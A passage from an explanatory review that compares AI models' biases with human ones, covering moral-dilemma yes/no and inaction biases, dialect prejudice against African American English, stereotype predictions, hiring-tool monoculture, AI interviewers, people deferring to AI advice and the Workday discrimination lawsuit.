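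The models also tended to answer "no". Someone who wants to stay in the job should answer "no" to "Do you quit?" and "yes" to "Do you stay?", so a model that answers "no" to both has reversed its decision. In everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, this kind of rewording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

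### Doing nothing or saying "no"

A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no". Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend will kill a badly injured deer if you ask in the first version, and unless you object in the second. Doing nothing leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets the friend kill it in the second, so if a model does nothing in both, its choice seems to depend more on avoiding action than on what happens to the deer.

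Each of the eight models did nothing in both versions of some dilemmas, from 6% to 55% of them depending on the model. Larger models did this less often than smaller ones from the same family. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% in the smaller model to 11% in the larger one. But doing nothing always meant answering "no", so a model that simply tended to say "no" would get the same score. Lee and colleagues also chose dilemmas that were likely to produce the bias and did not test any people, so their results can't show whether the larger models judge more like people.

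Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several possible causes in ten newer models. Huang asked about the same course of action in two ways, so that "yes" endorsed it in one question and "no" endorsed it in the other. The score is:

score = chance of endorsing it when that takes a "yes" − chance of endorsing it when that takes a "no"

A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always answers "no" scores −1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no". Huang's published figures imply a score of about −0.49 with the order reversed. The average, −0.70, measures the model's preference for the word "no", and half the difference, 0.21, measures its preference for whichever option came last. Reasoning moved the overall score 0.70 closer to zero.

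GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models tested, seemed almost free of the problem, with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, with a score of 0.42 on a similar scale. So not all models tend to say "no". Huang was not trying to compare models with people, so it remains unclear how far the newest models differ from people.

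### Where the moral biases come from

Cheung and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

The base model alone would be weak evidence, since base models follow instructions poorly. Centaur strengthens the case because it was also fine-tuned, but on data from experiments with people, and it did not acquire the biases. The likely cause is therefore something specific to chatbot training rather than fine-tuning in general. This supports the view that models have a bias of their own, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and Itzhak and colleagues traced a different set of cognitive biases mainly to pretraining.

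Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model on what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Raters may well prefer a cautious answer each time they see one. They would notice the inconsistency only if they saw the same dilemma worded two ways.

Models come closer to people on simpler moral choices. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were fairly close to human preferences, such as saving people over animals and more lives over fewer. Newer versions were not always closer than older ones.

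Matches between models' and people's judgements may depend on how the question is formatted. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

### A war crimes appeal

Judges are a useful comparison because, like recruiters, they make decisions about people for a living. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that 31 American federal judges had taken part in. The judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real one at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025).

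The case had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal point). Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o followed precedent whether or not the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to decide more like a human judge, and none worked.

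GPT-4o decided much as law students had in the same experiment, and not as judges had. This may be because legal writing explains decisions by rules and precedents and seldom attributes them to sympathy. A model trained on such writing would learn more about how judges justify their decisions than about how they reach them. Employers in the Milwaukee study showed a similar gap between what they said about hiring ex-offenders and what they did. Posner and Saran did not test this explanation or compare GPT-4o with a base model.

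The experiment also had only 31 judges across four versions, or about eight per version, so it may have missed a weak effect of precedent on them. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture by Posner, describes a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The AI again followed the rules more strictly than the judges did.

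### Speakers of African American English

Audits with names suggest that most newer models do not put Black applicants at a disadvantage, but tests with dialect give a different result. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with standard English translations. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which was translated as "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Without mentioning race, the researchers put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

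The researchers then compared the results with studies from 1933 to 2012 in which Americans picked adjectives from a list to describe African Americans. The adjectives that models linked with the dialect were most similar to the answers from 1933 and were even more negative overall. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two of the three older models gave descriptions more positive than any that people had given.

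Hofmann and colleagues therefore describe the models' hidden stereotypes as worse than any ever recorded in people. But they are comparing people's descriptions of a racial group with models' descriptions of someone who wrote in a particular way. People also judge speakers by dialect. In an experiment that the paper cites, listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy, less educated and more criminal when the speaker used African American English. To show that models are harsher than people, researchers would have to ask people about the tweets the models judged.

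The stereotypes affected the models' legal decisions as well as their job suggestions. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time if the text was in African American English and 22.8% if it was in standard English. No human jurors judged the same cases.

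GPT-3.5 had learned from human feedback, a form of preference training, and its predecessor GPT-3 had not. The table shows how favourable their descriptions were, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| What the model described | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, named directly | +0.22 | +1.05 |
| A speaker of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback seems to have made the models' direct answers much more positive but barely changed how they judge the dialect. The prejudice against the dialect therefore probably came from pretraining text. If so, models learned this bias from people, but it is closer to the attitudes of the 1930s than to the ones people express today.

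Developers' choices may have contributed. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. Reward models also often give text in the dialect lower scores.

Models released in the second half of 2024 still judged the dialect more harshly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The rating gaps between versions were mostly small to moderate when the models saw one tweet at a time, but grew when they saw both together, by about half on average in DeepSeek-V3. Employers who ask a model to rank applicants may therefore get more of this bias than those who have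 it score each application separately.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in often made the side-by-side ratings worse, whereas naming African Americans had led the earlier models to give positive descriptions. The effects may have differed because the label named a way of writing and not a race. Kondapally and colleagues had no human raters, and their ratings of some traits, such as "articulate", partly measure how formal the writing is. People might also rate a casual tweet as less articulate than its standard English version.

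### What different groups see in a picture

*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg, 2026) uses abstract art and Rorschach inkblots, which have no agreed meaning, so that neither people nor models can rely on familiar stereotypes. Some participants said what the pictures brought to mind. Others predicted what members of a group such as women, Republicans or early risers would say. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 did both tasks, and the prompt for the first task assigned them a group identity.

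A language model then tried to tell from the words alone which of two opposite groups an answer belonged to. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini was right in this role:

| Who answered | Men and women: own answers | Men and women: predicted answers | Five pairs of groups: own answers | Five pairs of groups: predicted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 75% | 53% | 74% |
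| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 85% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 | 60% | 90% | 69% | 90% |

People's group hardly affected what they saw in the pictures, but other people expected the groups to differ, and the models predicted much larger differences. Zhao and colleagues argue that the models' error differs in kind from the human one, because people exaggerated tendencies already present in the answers, while the models' predictions matched neither the real differences between groups nor the models' own answers under an assigned identity. They call the models' error "stereotype hallucination". Fine-tuning the models on the participants' answers did not stop it.

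The study's design partly explains the contrast in the table. Hundreds of people made the human predictions, each with their own idea of what Republicans or women are like. The models' predictions came from asking the same two models repeatedly, so they were bound to be more uniform and easier to sort. The program that sorted them was also a language model, which may recognise a model's stereotypes more easily than a person's. The human predictions also went well beyond the real differences. The evidence that models stereotype more strongly than people is therefore better than the evidence that they stereotype differently.

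The result matters for hiring because researchers sometimes ask a model to predict what a recruiter would do. A model that caricatures how women or Republicans see an inkblot might also caricature how recruiters choose.

### Rewards, penalties and machine-written text

Rozado's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), published by the Manhattan Institute, an American policy institute, extends his earlier work on résumés to 24 other kinds of decision. Twenty models chose between two people using documents such as loan applications, medical notes and police reports. Being chosen brought a benefit in half of the scenarios, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place, and a harm in the other half, such as a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped the second time.

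The models chose the woman for 56.4% of the benefits but the man for only 51.3% of the penalties. If they simply favoured women, the two figures should have been about equal. The models also chose whoever came first in the prompt for 57.2% of the benefits, but this preference was much weaker or absent for penalties. Women had no reliable advantage in the two medical scenarios, an organ transplant and emergency treatment.

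Ethnicity made very little difference. The models chose White candidates for benefits slightly less often when the documents stated ethnicity, and about equally often when only names suggested it. The contrast between stated race and names also appeared in the tests of Olmo 3. Rozado didn't give these choices to people, so the results can't show whether a human official would have treated the candidates differently.

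*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preference for machine-written text with people's. Both chose between comparable items, such as products or academic papers, where a person had written one description and a model had written the other. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. If those descriptions were just better, people should have preferred them about as often. The models' preference for their own résumé summaries therefore seems to be part of a wider tendency.

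### How the cases compare

The results fall into four groups:

| Compared with people | Judgements |
|---|---|
| Close | Whom a self-driving car should spare; the war crimes appeal, if the comparison is with students |
| Stronger | Preference for inaction; preference for machine-written text; belief that groups see pictures differently |
| Different in kind | Answering "no" to opposite questions; following precedent over sympathy, if the comparison is with judges; possibly the content of the stereotypes about pictures |
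| Unknown, for lack of a direct comparison | Judgements of dialect; choices between men and women for benefits and penalties |

The hiring results only partly hold in other settings. Models also slightly favour women when deciding other benefits, but hardly do so when deciding penalties. They slightly favour Black applicants in hiring, but judged people who write in African American English more harshly, as humans also tend to do. Both preferences seem to depend on a visible sign of race or gender in a decision that could look discriminatory.

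Chatbot training probably caused the preference for inaction and the tendency to say "no", while the prejudice against African American English probably came from human text and survived post-training. A model that passes an audit with Black and White names may therefore still mark down an applicant whose cover letter is in that dialect.

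## Would a model that matched the average recruiter have the same effect as many recruiters?

Even if a model treated each applicant exactly as the average recruiter would, it could still change the job market. Recruiters decide separately, but a model can repeat the same decision at every employer that uses it.

### Ten employers or one model

The 108 large American companies replied to about 25% of applicants with White names and 23% of those with Black names. If a White applicant applies for ten jobs at these rates and the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.75 to the tenth power, or 5.6%. If all ten employers instead use one model with the same reply rates, and it always gives the same answer about the same person, the chance that a White applicant gets no reply is 75%, because the model rejects the same people every time.

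| Ten applications | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of replies, either way | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Chance of no reply from ten independent employers | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Chance of no reply from one model used ten times | 75% | 77% |

An audit of average callback rates would find the model and the employers equally biased. But the model gives all its callbacks to a quarter of the applicants and none to the rest. In this example, many more people of both races get no callbacks under the model, while the racial gap in the share who get none grows only slightly, from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points.

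Real cases fall between these extremes. Human recruiters often agree about a weak applicant, and a model's answer depends on the job. Employers also differ widely in how much they discriminate, so a Black applicant rejected by one company may get fairer treatment at the next. If every company used a model that matched the average, applicants would lose the chance of finding a fairer one.

The effect of a shared algorithm also depends on how employers use its scores. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if each firm hires the best remaining candidate, the runner-up at one firm may well get the job at the next, because the winner is no longer available. But a shared algorithm does shut people out when every firm rejects anyone below the same fixed score.

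### One vendor and 156 employers

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicted that more people would fail everywhere they applied if employers' algorithms shared components. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, from December 2018 to December 2022.

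The company's screening tools used applicants' results in 12 or 16 online games, which measured traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The program then scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections, because a typical position attracted far too many applications for people to review. Since the tools were not language models, the study is evidence about what happens when employers share a vendor, not about what language models learn from text.

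Across all positions together, the programs recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The second rate is 90% of the first, which passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then examined each position separately, as American guidelines require. They found adverse impact wherever a group's rate was below 80% of the most successful group's and the difference was statistically reliable:

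| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 10.62% | 25.87% |
| Asian applicants | 5.32% | 14.74% |
| White applicants | 0.46% | 0.82% |

If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended as often as the most successful group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have passed. These differences remained even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program. An audit under New York City's law on hiring algorithms might miss them, because the city's guidance appears to let a vendor pool results from many employers.

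Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, concludes that such tools "increase racial bias". The data cannot show an increase because no human recruiters screened the same applicants. Adverse impact also differs from bias as defined in this debate. The researchers had no measure of how qualified the applicants were, so they could not compare equally qualified people.

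Rejections did cluster on the same people. Among applicants who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied for ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. But only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 20 people.

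Part of the cause is that the company reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Some employers also shared the same program, although few people applied to two such employers.

Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment on 108 large companies, in which about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the companies decided independently. The contrast probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor. Kline, Rose and Walters designed the fictitious applicants for that experiment to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected by all ten recruiters even if each recruiter decided separately.

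The researchers also simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's programs, and even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions related to those an applicant had sought, the applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

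Employers might try to avoid the problem by buying from different developers. That may not help much with language models, since after post-training, the ten that Bone and colleagues tested rejected many of the same applicants.

### One interviewer for thousands of applicants

Replacing many people with one machine can also improve hiring. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies, on applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review, the firm received 70,884 applications, and the researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

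The AI interviewer was a language model combined with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. It used the same interview guide as the human interviewers, asked its own follow-up questions and told applicants that it was an AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the results of a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely than those in the human group to get an offer from recruiters (9.73% versus 8.70%), 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In the newer version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

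The evidence about differences between groups is weaker. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* says AI interviewers appear to have avoided some biases, because applicants reported about half as much gender discrimination. In the underlying survey, 3.30% of applicants reported it after an AI interview and 5.98% after a human one. These figures measure how applicants felt about their treatment, so they could improve without men and women receiving offers at more equal rates.

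Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the improvement to consistency. Human interviewers vary in what they ask and how they ask it, which adds noise to the information recruiters receive. The AI covered more topics and varied less. Consistency helped here because the AI only gathered information, and 131 different recruiters still evaluated that information. A biased program that made the decisions would be just as consistent, and applicants would lose the chance that another recruiter might judge them differently.

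The experiment cannot show whether a model copies recruiters' preferences, because the recruiters still made the choices. Jabarian also accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study ended.

### People who follow a model's advice

Many employers have a person review a model's recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study by Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), tested whether this review restores independent judgement. Each of its 528 online participants read five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so a sensible shortlist had to contain two people from one group and one from the other.

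Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had in fact set the recommendations themselves. They based the moderate bias on tests of real embedding models, and made the severe bias as extreme as possible. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant's shortlist was mostly White:

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
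|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately in favour of White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately in favour of the other group | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

The widely quoted figure of 90% therefore applies to high-status jobs and to advice that never recommended anyone from the other group. The results for moderately biased advice matter more in practice. Participants given that advice favoured White candidates at a rate not reliably different from the AI's. They followed the advice in both directions, whether or not it matched racial stereotypes.

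The candidates were about equally good, so following the AI's advice did not mean choosing a clearly worse one. Participants might have resisted more if it had. They were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience did not noticeably change the results. Even participants who called the advice poor moved towards it in some conditions. Taking an Implicit Association Test on race and status beforehand seemed to increase choices that went against stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable.

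If recruiters behave in the same way, ten employers using the same model could still make nearly the same decision, even if each had its own human reviewer. The model would determine which way the decisions were biased, even though a person approved each rejection.

### The legal defence

Under American law, an employer accused of using a biased model would gain little by arguing that a human recruiter would have made the same choice. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, and a recruiter who did so would break the same law.

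The law also covers practices that unintentionally exclude one group much more than another. Evidence of this adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but does not prove that the employer acted illegally. The employer can show that the practice serves a real business need, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory method would serve it as well. Human recruiters may be one such method, so the comparison helps the applicant if they would have been fairer. The employer still has to justify the practice even if recruiters would have been just as biased.

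Liability for unintended discrimination has been less secure since a 2025 executive order by President Trump put it under scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues think it is unclear how the order will affect future policy.

The best-known test is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). His complaint describes one system screening applicants for many employers, as in the calculation above. He sued soon after ChatGPT appeared, so the screening probably did not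 involve a chat model.

Mobley sued Workday, the software vendor, rather than the employers. In 2024, the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and declined to treat decisions by software differently from decisions by people. In June 2026, a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

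Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this "odd", because it seemed to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country instead. The refusal to dismiss only allowed claims to continue and did not decide whether the software discriminated. The case was still at that stage when *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (Hill, 2026) reported on it on 1 July.

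### Who is responsible for a copied bias?

The same defence is stronger as a moral argument. If a model only repeats what recruiters would have done, a company that adopts it seems to add no injustice of its own. The prejudice came from society, the applicant would have faced it anyway, and blaming the developer or the employer does not change the people who hold it.

Human recruiters, like models, learn prejudices from other people, and they are still to blame if they reject someone for being Black. A company that uses a model has even less excuse, because it can test the model with matched applications before screening any real applicants. Developers can also run such tests and retrain the model if it fails.

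The claim that the applicant would have been treated the same anyway also holds only for one job at a time. Ten employers using the same vendor's model could each honestly say that it rejects no more people than their recruiters did, while together they shut out applicants whom at least one of them would otherwise have hired. No single employer chose that result or could easily detect it. The vendor could detect it more easily because it holds the records of all ten. Bommasani and colleagues also want government agencies to monitor how much employers rely on the same algorithms.

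If a model is less biased than the recruiters it would replace, employers have a good reason to switch to it, because applicants would suffer while employers waited for a perfect one. But the developer still has no excuse for leaving in a known bias that it could easily reduce. The switch could also hurt applicants to the fairest employers, whose recruiters may have been less biased than the model.
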